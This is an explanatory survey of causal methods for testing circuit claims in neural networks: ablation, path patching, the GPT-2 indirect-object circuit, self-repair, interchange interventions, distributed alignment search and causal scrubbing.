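Suppose a network outputs y = 1 when h₁ + h₂ is at least 1, and y = 0 otherwise. Both units equal 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. In the clean run, setting either unit to 0 leaves y at 1, but setting both to 0 makes y = 0. A researcher who removes one unit at a time will therefore conclude that neither matters. Restoring either unit in the corrupted run gives y = 1, so both units pass the sufficiency test. With an AND gate, where the sum must reach 2, removing either unit changes y to 0, and restoring only one leaves y at 0.

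It is therefore worth testing in both directions, and testing groups as well as single parts. Since there are far too many groups to try them all, researchers usually propose a circuit first and test it as a unit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, distinguish four such tests:

| Input to the network | Values patched in | Parts patched | Expected result if the circuit is right |
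|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Corrupted | The circuit | The correct answer disappears |
| Corrupted | Clean | The circuit | The correct answer returns |
| Clean | Corrupted | Everything else | The correct answer survives |
| Corrupted | Clean | Everything else | The correct answer stays absent |

Restoring the circuit in a corrupted run is a looser test of sufficiency than isolating it in a clean run, because the restored activations can affect the output through connections outside the proposed circuit. If the experimenter instead corrupts every connection outside the circuit, the clean signal can only travel through the circuit.

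### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues carried out the best-known study of a whole circuit. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher score than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. They proposed that 26 attention heads solve the task with a simple procedure: list the names so far, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

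The researchers worked backwards from the output using path patching, which changes a head's effect along chosen paths only. To measure a head's direct effect on the logits, they ran the model on a task sentence, replaced that head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, and held all the other heads at their normal outputs. A few heads in the last layers had large effects. The researchers then looked for the heads that influence those heads, and continued back towards the input. In the table, "9.6" means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

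| Group | Heads | Proposed job |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about "John" to the word after its first occurrence |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", signal that the name has already occurred, and where |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal, using the previous-token heads' output |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the last word and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
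| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logits of names they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Write the answer when the name movers are missing |

Some of the evidence concerns the heads' causal roles as well as their importance. The researchers simulated a name mover attending fully to one name, and that name came out among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the S-inhibition heads, they built sentences that separated two kinds of information, the identity of the repeated name and its position. Let p be 1 when the heads carry the original position information and −1 when it is reversed. Let t be 1 for the original name information, 0 for a random name and −1 for a reversed one. After patching,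 the logit difference was approximately

2.31p + 0.99t

With both signals reversed, the formula predicts −3.30, and the observed value was −3.16. So these heads mainly pass on the position of the repeated name, and less information about which name it is. The evidence for some other groups of heads is weaker. Wang and colleagues list further checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads that they did not run for lack of time.

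Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, which was surprising because these heads write the answer. Other heads had started to write the correct name, and one of the negative name movers had switched to supporting it. The researchers labelled the eight strongest of the newly active heads backup name movers. Four of these already resembled name movers before the removal, while the rest behaved in several different ways. The network has something like an OR gate at its last step, so removing the name movers alone makes them look almost unnecessary.

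### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To evaluate the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues defined F(C) as the average logit difference when only the heads in C work normally and mean ablation removes all the others. M is the full model, and M∖K is the model without the heads in K. They set three criteria:

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every subset K of C.
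- Minimality: for every head v in C, there is some set K of other heads in C for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

A circuit can be faithful but incomplete. Suppose a model M contains two identical sub-circuits joined by an OR gate, and the proposed circuit C includes only the first. C matches the model perfectly, since either sub-circuit is sufficient alone. But if K is the whole of the first sub-circuit, C∖K is empty and fails, while M∖K still contains the second sub-circuit and succeeds. Minimality also needs the set K, because when a circuit includes both sub-circuits, removing one head from the first has no effect until the second is removed.

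The faithfulness gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. The completeness results were mixed. Twenty-six heads form about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested a selection. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small gaps. A greedy search, which at each step added the head that most changed the circuit's result, found a subset with a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire logit difference. The subsets from this search contained heads from several groups, and the researchers could not interpret them.

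Every head passed the minimality test, though some barely did. With the other three S-inhibition heads already removed, removing head 8.10 lowered the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. Removing backup head 11.9 lowered it only from 0.45 to 0.41, even with the best set found of other heads to remove first.

A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads had a faithfulness gap of 0.1, better than the full circuit's 0.46, but tests on random subsets of its heads easily showed that it was incomplete. Ranking the two circuits by faithfulness alone would therefore have favoured the worse explanation. Both scores depend on parts that neither circuit explains, because the researchers left every MLP running. When they removed all the MLPs after the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, meaning the model preferred the wrong name.

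The circuit led to a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, then mentioning Mary a second time should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" cut the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.23 and raised how often the model rated the wrong name as more likely from 0.7% to 23.4%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit, given enough effort.

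### How the scores depend on the method

The 87% figure is specific to one experiment. Miller and colleagues re-evaluated the circuit with small changes to the procedure and got very different numbers. Cutting individual connections instead of whole heads raised the score. When the cuts were made at the word positions the circuit specifies, which is arguably the version closest to the original hypothesis, the median score was well above 100%. The circuit therefore favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Resampling generally gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every word position also generally lowered the score. The score rose with the number of sentences used to compute the mean.

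The order of averaging also affects the result. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all sentences and then took the percentage. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Taking a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Because errors in opposite directions can cancel out, the overall percentage can be close to 100% even when the percentages for individual sentences are not. In the real data, individual sentences varied widely, with a few reaching tens of thousands of percent.

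Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Their clearest example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Resampling replaces them with identical copies, so the connection appears unnecessary, whereas zeroing removes them and the program fails. Three automatic circuit-finding methods seemed to make mistakes on such networks when researchers compared the circuits they found using resampling with a "correct" circuit defined by zeroing. Once both sides used resampling, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly. Similarly, zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the indirect-object circuit to include whatever determines that a name comes next, while mean ablation suits one who takes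 that as given.

A score of 87% is hard to judge without a comparison. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the criteria into statistical tests. Their equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the full model on individual inputs. If the circuit performs as well as the full model, this should happen about half the time, and they allowed anything from 40% to 60%. Their independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining network's scores are still statistically related to the full model's. Their minimality test adds random paths to the circuit and checks whether removing one of the circuit's own connections has a larger effect than removing a connection from the added paths, which are presumably useless.

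Two circuits that programmers had built into small transformers passed all three tests. A circuit for continuing repeated sequences, found in a small trained transformer, passed the tests of independence and minimality. The indirect-object circuit failed all three, and deleting about 20% of its connections had little effect on its faithfulness. It still matched the model significantly better than random circuits did, even when these contained 90% as many connections as the whole model, and removing it did more harm than removing random circuits of its own size.

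A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when they detect no problem, so a test with too little statistical power could pass a bad circuit. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens, but low power can't explain why the indirect-object circuit failed. They also found that, when they patched in corrupted values, knocking out the entire model had less effect than knocking out the indirect-object circuit alone. This did not happen with zero ablation, and they concluded that the effect of a knockout is not enough to judge a circuit.

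### Self-repair and the Hydra effect

Backup behaviour also occurs outside GPT-2 small. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. They compared each layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the winning word's logit while everything else stays fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when the researchers replace the layer's output and let all later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, though one would expect it to be at least as large because removing a layer should also disrupt the later layers that use its output.

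Two kinds of response explained the difference. Removing one attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more to the winning word, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which normally lower the winning word's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together made up for about 70% of the drop in the word's logit. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads arise from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation.

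A toy model from McGrath and colleagues shows how a later part of a network can hide a component from an ablation, either by cancelling its output or by replacing it. Let x = u be the component's output and y = x + f(x, u) the network's output, where f is the later part's contribution. If f = −x, the later part cancels x, and y is 0 with or without x. If f is 0 when x = u and u otherwise, the later part replaces x only when x is missing, and y always equals u. Removing x changes the output of neither network, even though x supplies the whole output of the second in every ordinary run.

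Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair on ordinary text after removing single heads. They measured it as the change in the correct word's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head normally adds 0.5 to the logit, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was usually partial and varied greatly from word to word. In some cases the logit rose after the removal.

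Part of the repair comes from rescaling, without any head or neuron responding. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the final running vector by a number proportional to its length. If a head's output points roughly the same way as the rest of the vector, removing the head makes the vector shorter, so the network divides by a smaller number and magnifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. They tested one head in Pythia-160M on the words where it mattered most. Zeroing the head caused this magnification on all of those words, and resampling caused it on about 91% of them. Some apparent self-repair is therefore a by-product of how the experimenter removed the part.

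Another source of compensation is erasure, in which a later component cancels part of an earlier one's contribution. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of the last MLP's 11,008 neurons often made up for 10% or more of one head's effect.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that such opposition explains self-repair in general. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion weights to judge statements true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. One or two MLP neurons per model carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers described every possible replacement value v for such a neuron by a dose:

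λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here m is the average of the neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the current statement. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 replaces it with the partner's value.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so m = 2. For the true statement, Δ is −2, and zeroing the neuron gives a dose of −2, well past a full swap. For the false statement, Δ is 2, and zeroing gives a dose of +2, which strengthens the signal for "false". Zeroing therefore pushes both verdicts in the same direction, although the experimenter meant to remove the neuron's information.

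Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each later component supported the correct verdict at different doses. Between −1 and 1, the contribution E was close to a straight line:

E = b + γλ

A component with a negative slope γ is a counterweight, because it supports the verdict less when the main neuron's signal is stronger. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at 0.5 and −0.5 fairly well. This is evidence against the idea that a backup stays inactive until something breaks, because such a component would not respond until the dose reached some threshold, and would then respond suddenly. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. The study's main experiments covered a single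 task with a one-word answer, and three heads did not fit the line, so "self-repair" may still refer to several processes.

Rushing and Nanda found that, on more varied text, GPT-2 small's backup name movers sometimes move names even when the regular ones are intact. The backups may have the same job as the regular heads, but less need to do it because the earlier heads usually act first. Previous-token and induction heads, however, did not seem to benefit from self-repair. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) studied models that make predictions from tables of data, and found that performance sometimes dropped immediately after a layer was lost, then recovered in later layers. In one of these models, TabPFN 2.5, performance typically did not recover when the damage was in an early layer.

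A small effect from removing one part is thus weak evidence that the part is unimportant. Rushing and Nanda think most circuit studies still identify the main components, because these matter so much more than the others that even a large underestimate of their importance would not exclude them. The studies are more likely to miss components of borderline importance.

### Groups of neurons with more than one working subset

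In 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published a demonstration using a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer was "Scar". Removing a group of 18 neurons from the language model Qwen3-32B made it answer "Simba" and lowered the probability of "Scar" to 0.24. With 18 random neurons removed from the same layers instead, the probability was still 0.91. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, accepts this as a causal experiment but points out that it doesn't show how many of the 18 neurons were needed for the effect, or whether other neurons could have produced it. Yavuz studied these questions in smaller models, using groups of 12 neurons, which are small enough that all 4,096 subsets could be tested.

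The first study tested Qwen3-0.6B on ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Zeroing 12 selected neurons cut the answer margin (the correct answer's logit minus the other's) by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The effects of zeroing each selected neuron separately added up almost exactly to the effect of zeroing them together. Zeroing the group also cut the margin on rephrased and new questions. These results look good by the usual standards.

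But when Yavuz replaced these neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, the margin hardly changed. The activations were nearly the same on every question, with a typical magnitude of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. The model relied on a roughly constant signal from these neurons, and nothing suggested that they carried information about Paris or any other answer. A control with random neurons could not have revealed this, because it only tests whether the chosen neurons matter more than others.

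The second study used questions with an intermediate step, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer it, a model must get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz wrote 20 such chains and kept those each model could solve. For each chain, he copied the activations of 12 neurons from a simpler source question, which asked who the main character is, into the full question. A flip means the model then scored the intermediate answer ("Simba") above the final one ("Scar").

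| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flips with 12 selected neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flips with 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest subset that flips the answer, median (range) | 4 (1–6) | 2 (1–8) | 2 (1–7) |
| Flipped chains with two non-overlapping subsets that each flip the answer | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

The full group was rarely necessary. In 17 of the 28 flipped chains, two sets with no neuron in common could each change the answer, so no single neuron was necessary for the flip. A researcher who stopped at the first working subset could have reported either set as the cause. For the *Lion King* chain, the smallest working subsets had 4, 8 and 7 neurons in the three models.

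A second set seemed more likely to exist when the model was less confident. Non-overlapping subsets appeared in 13 of the 15 flipped chains with a normal margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. That makes sense, since a small change is enough to flip a close decision. So whether a group appears unique depends partly on the question. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs a fresh test.

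These neurons carried more specific information than those in the first study. They kept their effect when Yavuz rephrased the question and had much less effect on other chains. But patching in activations from an unrelated chain's full question also lowered the margin considerably, so part of the effect came merely from disrupting the original answer.

The study is small, with at most 11 chains per model and no model above 1.7 billion weights. Yavuz drew only one random group for each question and intervened only at the last word. The selection method favoured neurons with strong individual effects, so it may have missed neurons that work only in combination. Yavuz did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons, so the results are not direct evidence about them.

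### Specificity

A part can be necessary for a task because it is necessary for every task. Cutting a factory's power line stops production, but the line has no special role in making any one product. *The Neuroscience Lens*, an online guide to testing claims about circuits, addresses this problem with double dissociation, a test from the study of brain injuries. In a double dissociation, removing circuit A harms task A and spares task B, while removing circuit B harms task B and spares task A.

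The test needs both halves of this pattern. Suppose removing the indirect-object circuit ruins GPT-2 small's choice of names but not its ability to complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The name task might be more fragile, and any damage of that size would hurt it first. If removing the circuit for years ruins the year task but not the name task, fragility can't explain both results.

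With k circuits and k tasks, researchers can record the damage in a grid, where Dᵢⱼ is the loss on task j after removing circuit i. If each circuit is specific to its own task, the values are large on the diagonal, where i = j, and small elsewhere. A row of large values suggests that many tasks share that circuit. A column of large values suggests that the task depends on many circuits or is easy to disturb. According to *The Neuroscience Lens*, most studies report only the diagonal.

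How informative such a grid is depends on the tasks it compares. Two very different tasks will be easy to separate even if each circuit serves a broad function, such as copying any earlier word. Comparing the name task with another task that involves copying but has no repeated name is a stricter test. Real circuits may also share parts, so some damage off the diagonal doesn't refute a claim about a mechanism, but it does rule out describing the shared parts as specific to one task.

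### Locating a fact and editing it

People often want to locate a mechanism so they can change it. In 2022 Meng and colleagues used patching to look for where GPT models recall facts. Their method, causal tracing, adds noise to the words naming the subject, so that the model no longer gives the right answer, and then restores clean activations at one place at a time. Restoring activations in certain MLP layers did much to recover the right answer, which suggested that the model retrieves the fact there. They then developed ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer.

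In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether facts are best edited in the layers where tracing locates them. They traced individual facts in the language model GPT-J and edited them at different layers. The size of the tracing effect at a layer had almost no relation to how well an edit worked there. Some layers were better for editing than others, but they tended to be the same ones for different facts, wherever tracing had located each fact. They also tried variants of the editing task that were closer to what tracing measures. They found a relation in only one variant, and it was weak. In that variant, the edit had to make the model give the correct answer despite the noise used in tracing.

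Tracing restores an activation that the model normally computes and measures how much of the original answer returns, while editing creates a new computation that only has to outweigh the original one somewhere before the output. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so an edit can do this in a layer that contributed little to the original answer. A successful edit therefore doesn't confirm that the fact was stored in the edited layer, and a failed edit doesn't show that tracing identified the wrong location.

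## Tests of substitutability by replacing parts with a proposed equivalent

Removing a component shows whether a network needs it, but not what it computes. To test a proposed role, researchers replace the component and check whether the network responds as their hypothesis predicts. Suppose a small network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and a researcher has a hypothesis about the information held in one group of its activations, site L.

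There are three kinds of substitute:

- **An equivalent activation.** The experimenter copies L's activation from another input on which, according to the hypothesis, L holds the same value. The output should stay the same.
- **A value dictated by an algorithm.** The experimenter gives L a different value, usually by copying an activation from an input on which L should hold it. A simple algorithm gives the output that should follow.
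- **A different function.** The experimenter replaces the computation that produces L's activation, for instance with a few lines of code.

### Patching a sum

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains interchange interventions using a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = x + y, stores it at location L, and then adds z. Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). In the algorithm, S is 9 on the source input, so running the base input with S set to 9 gives 9 + 3 = 12. In the network, the experimenter copies L's activation from the source run into the base run. If the hypothesis is right, the output changes from 6 to 12.

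An output of 12 rules out several, but not all, of the other hypotheses. The table shows what the network should output for different contents of L, assuming that those contents affect the output only through L.

| What L holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 9, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 9 |
| y | 9 | 13 |
| z | 9 | 8 |
| x + y | 12 | 16 |
| x + z | 12 | 11 |
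| y + z | 12 | 15 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 18 |

Each number in the source (4, 5, 6) is 3 larger than the corresponding number in the base, so this source reveals only how many of the numbers L carries. The source (4, 9, 5) distinguishes all eight combinations of numbers that L could carry.

One successful patch is therefore weak evidence, and researchers test many pairs of inputs. If x, y and z can each be any digit from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs of base and source. Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of pairs for which the patched network gives the algorithm's answer:

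IIA = share of pairs (b, s) with N(b; L := L(s)) = A(b; S := S(s))

Here N is the network, A is the algorithm, b is the base and s is the source.

Whether an IIA of 75% is impressive depends on the task. Suppose the algorithm outputs "p and q", where p and q are each true half the time, and a researcher tests a site that supposedly holds p. Patching p should change the output only if q is true and the two inputs differ in p, which happens for a quarter of the pairs. A site with no effect would therefore have an IIA of 75%. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting the IIA of a site with no effect for comparison, or by including more pairs on which the output should change.

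The Stanford AI Lab points out that a network can answer every ordinary input correctly and still have a low interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). It may be using a different algorithm, or it may store the variable somewhere other than the patched location. Developers who want a network to follow a particular algorithm can use interchange intervention training, which adds patched runs to the network's training and treats the algorithm's answers as correct. This method builds a network with a known structure, but doesn't reveal how an existing network works.

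### Causal abstraction

IIA approximates a stricter relation called causal abstraction. To define it, one needs an alignment, which assigns each variable of the algorithm to certain activations and supplies a function τ that translates their values into values of the variable. The algorithm A is a causal abstraction of the network N if, for every input x and every intervention i that the alignment covers,

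τ(Nᵢ(x)) = A_τ(i)(τ(x))

In the first route, the experimenter intervenes on the network, lets it run, and translates the result into the algorithm's terms. In the second, the experimenter translates the input and the intervention, then runs the algorithm. Both routes must lead to the same result. In the adding network, copying L's activation from (4, 5, 6) translates into setting S to 9, and both routes should lead to 12.

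The equation requires exact agreement on intermediate variables as well as the output. IIA is easier to satisfy because it compares only outputs and uses only activations that the network produces on real inputs.

An algorithm can be a causal abstraction of a network even if the network's connections are much more complex than the algorithm's. L may receive input from z, and its activations may correlate with z, so a probe could read z from L. But if the patched network gives the algorithm's answer for every pair of inputs, this information about z has no effect on the sum.

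Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences with several words like "every" and "no". The dataset's creators had labelled it with a tree-shaped logical procedure. A BERT model reached 88.5% accuracy on new examples, and interchange interventions showed that it partly followed the tree's structure. A recurrent network, an older design, reached 46.3% and showed no such structure. This suggests that the structure contributed to BERT's success, but the two networks differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish that.

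In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) later extended the theory to variables spread across overlapping groups of neurons. They also described many other methods in the same terms, including ablation, path patching, sparse autoencoders and steering. For example, studying how a single component mediates a network's behaviour amounts to testing an algorithm whose only variables are, in order, the input, the component and the output. Such an algorithm does not specify what the component computes.

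### Distributed alignment search

A variable may not correspond to any neuron or group of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example. A network takes two inputs, p and q, each 0 or 1, and computes "p and q" using two hidden units:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

It outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four inputs.

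One test of whether h₁ holds p uses (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Setting p to 1 in the algorithm gives "true". The patched network combines h₁ from the source, which is 0.60, with h₂ from the base, which is 0.94. They add up to 1.54, so the network outputs "false". This differs from the algorithm's output, so the hypothesis fails.

But the weights have only rotated the vector (p, q) by 20 degrees, so rotating (h₁, h₂) back by 20 degrees recovers p and q exactly. If the experimenter then replaces the first coordinate with its value from the source and rotates forward again by 20 degrees, the result is h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, so the network outputs "true". The algorithm was right, but the experimenter had been testing it along the wrong axes.

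Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds a suitable rotation by training:

1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables V, a layer of the network and a number of dimensions k.
2. Draw pairs of a base b and a source s. For each pair, use the algorithm to compute the answer for b with V set to its value on s.
3. Start with a random rotation matrix R. Rotate the layer's activation vectors from both runs, replace the first k entries of the base's vector with those of the source, and rotate the result back.
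4. Let the network finish the run. Measure the cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives little probability to the algorithm's answer.
5. Adjust R to reduce this loss, leaving the network's own weights unchanged, and repeat.
6. Compute the IIA with the final R, preferably on new pairs.

If Rₖ is the first k rows of R, the patched activation is

h_R(b, s) = h_b + Rₖᵀ(Rₖh_s − Rₖh_b)

and training looks for

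R* = argmin_R Σ CE[N(b; h := h_R(b, s)), A(b; V := V(s))]

where CE is the cross-entropy and the sum runs over the training pairs. With k = 1, this is the same as patching a single direction, except that DAS learns which direction to patch.

Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on a network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and compares the results. In the network's first layer, DAS found subspaces for the two checks with an IIA of 100%. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached only 60%, where guessing would give about 50%. An alternative algorithm, in which the layer stores the identity of the first object, scored about 50% even with DAS. The scores are the best of three training runs and were measured on the training data, so they may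 be somewhat inflated.

The second test used a BERT model and pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". Some of the pairs contained "not". The proposed algorithm has one variable for the negation and another for whether the first word implies the second. DAS again found an alignment with an IIA of 100%, this time in layer 9. Geiger and colleagues then trained a second rotation inside the subspace for the word relation and could split it almost perfectly into one part for each word, with an IIA of 97–98%. So the subspace held the two words, and the model may not have computed the relation between them by that point.

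The same ambiguity affects the adding network. If L stores x and y separately, patching all of L still changes the output from 6 to 12, because later layers do the addition. A high IIA for x + y therefore shows that the information needed for the sum passes through L. To find out whether the network has already added the numbers, researchers can look for a smaller part of L where patching changes x alone, which would give an output of 9. In the network that compares pairs of objects, a similar search inside the subspace for the first check found nothing (the IIA was about 51%). This supports the claim that the network had computed whether the objects matched.

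Because DAS involves training, it can also produce a good score on a network that has not learned the task. Geiger and colleagues ran it on untrained networks that performed the matching task at chance. It had no success in small networks, but the IIA rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. A DAS score should therefore be compared with the score from a random network of the same size. Even a score well above that baseline can come from a pathway that the network does not normally use.

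### Different algorithms on different inputs

An IIA of 70% does not show whether the network follows the algorithm perfectly on some inputs and never on the rest, or does something slightly different from the algorithm on every input. In the first case, the network might follow the algorithm on 84% of inputs. If a patch works only when both the base and the source are among those inputs, it succeeds for 0.84 × 0.84, or about 70%, of pairs.

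Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it could perfectly add three numbers from 1 to 10. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) at each layer to look for representations of each number, the sum of each pair, and the total. They could patch each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total at layer 11. The change between these layers was gradual, and none of the partial sums fitted perfectly. The best fit among them was the sum of the first two numbers, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the third number can't affect its processing of the second.

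The total had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% at every layer, including layers where the model had not added anything yet. Patching the total, like patching a whole layer, carries over everything relevant about the source. Pîslar and colleagues call this the trivial model, which is perfectly accurate but contains no information about the intermediate steps.

They then let different inputs follow different algorithms. They tested the patches for every pair of inputs and used a greedy search to assign as many inputs as possible to each algorithm while keeping its IIA above a chosen threshold. Any remaining inputs went to the trivial model. The strength of the combined hypothesis is the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model.

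Combining algorithms helped most when the threshold was high. On a second task, where GPT-2 small evaluated 64 logical expressions, individual algorithms covered at most half the inputs at an IIA threshold of 100%. One combination covered 75% and another 88%. At a threshold of 80%, all individual and combined algorithms covered every input.

However, the same interventions determined the groups of inputs and the scores, so a combined hypothesis partly restates the results it is supposed to explain. A rule for the groups, such as "the model adds the first two numbers early if the first is small", would be more convincing if it also predicted which patches work on new inputs. The logic task has only 64 inputs, and the search used all of them, so none are left for such a test.

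### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions usually aim to change the output in a predictable way. Causal scrubbing instead makes every replacement that should leave the behaviour unchanged. Chan and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 in *Causal Scrubbing*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

Suppose a network receives three numbers and decides whether the first or the second is greater than 3. According to the hypothesis, component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, and component D combines the results. Component C and the third number are irrelevant. Scrubbing the network on (5, 6, 7) then works backwards from the output:

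1. The correct answer is "true", so draw another input with the same answer, such as (2, 9, 1). D should now produce the value it would have on this input.
2. On (2, 9, 1), the first number fails the check and the second passes. For A, draw an input whose first number also fails, such as (1, 7, 8), and give A the number 1.
3. For B, draw an input whose second number also passes, such as (0, 4, 5), and give B the number 4.
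4. Fill in everything else that A, B and D receive, including C's output, from random inputs.

If the hypothesis is right, the network should still answer "true", even though it has not processed the 5, the 6 or the 7. The researchers repeat this for many inputs and compare the network's average performance with its normal performance.

Redwood Research also tested a small transformer that judges whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. They hypothesized that heads 1.0 and 2.0 check that the sequence starts with an opening bracket and contains equally many of both kinds, and that head 2.1 checks that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point. If this is right, the model should still answer "balanced" for "(())" when the output of heads 1.0 and 2.0 is replaced with their output on "())(" and the output of head 2.1 is replaced with its output on "((((". Neither of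 these replacement sequences is balanced, but each passes the check that the hypothesis assigns to the heads in question.

Causal scrubbing randomises all the supposedly irrelevant parts together, so a hypothesis that leaves out something important will usually do badly. But it tests only whether inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent are interchangeable, which Redwood Research acknowledge is not enough to rule out every incorrect hypothesis.

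### Hypotheses that pass one test and fail another

IIA and causal scrubbing can give conflicting results. Both can also conflict with a third approach, which compares the network's intermediate values with the algorithm's on ordinary inputs, one step at a time.

| Hypothesis | IIA | Causal scrubbing | Step-by-step comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes an invented step that affects nothing | Passes | Passes | Fails |
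| Leaves out one of two identical copies | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Has every stage store the whole input | Fails | Passes | Fails |

Suppose someone invents a step in the addition algorithm that records whether x is even, and assigns the resulting variable to a unit whose activation never changes. No later step uses the variable. Patching therefore has no effect on the output of either the network or the algorithm, so the IIA is perfect. Scrubbing also detects no problem. Only the step-by-step comparison shows that the unit's activation doesn't depend on whether x is even.

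Suppose the network computes x + y at two sites, L and L′, and uses their average, while the hypothesis includes only L. On ordinary inputs, L always has the right value and the next step is correct. But patching L from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) gives an average of (9 + 3) / 2 = 6 and an output of 6 + 3 = 9, while the algorithm gives 9 + 3 = 12. The hypothesis also fails under scrubbing, which replaces the value at L′ with random sums because the hypothesis treats that site as irrelevant.

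In the last case, the hypothesis is that every component stores the entire input. Scrubbing can then replace an activation only with one from an identical input, so performance can't fall and the hypothesis passes without any real test. It fails on IIA because it doesn't compute an answer to compare with the network's.

Causal scrubbing compares average performance, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out, whereas interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) counts each wrong answer. Researchers also need to patch several sites together, because patching one at a time can miss redundancy, just as single ablations can.

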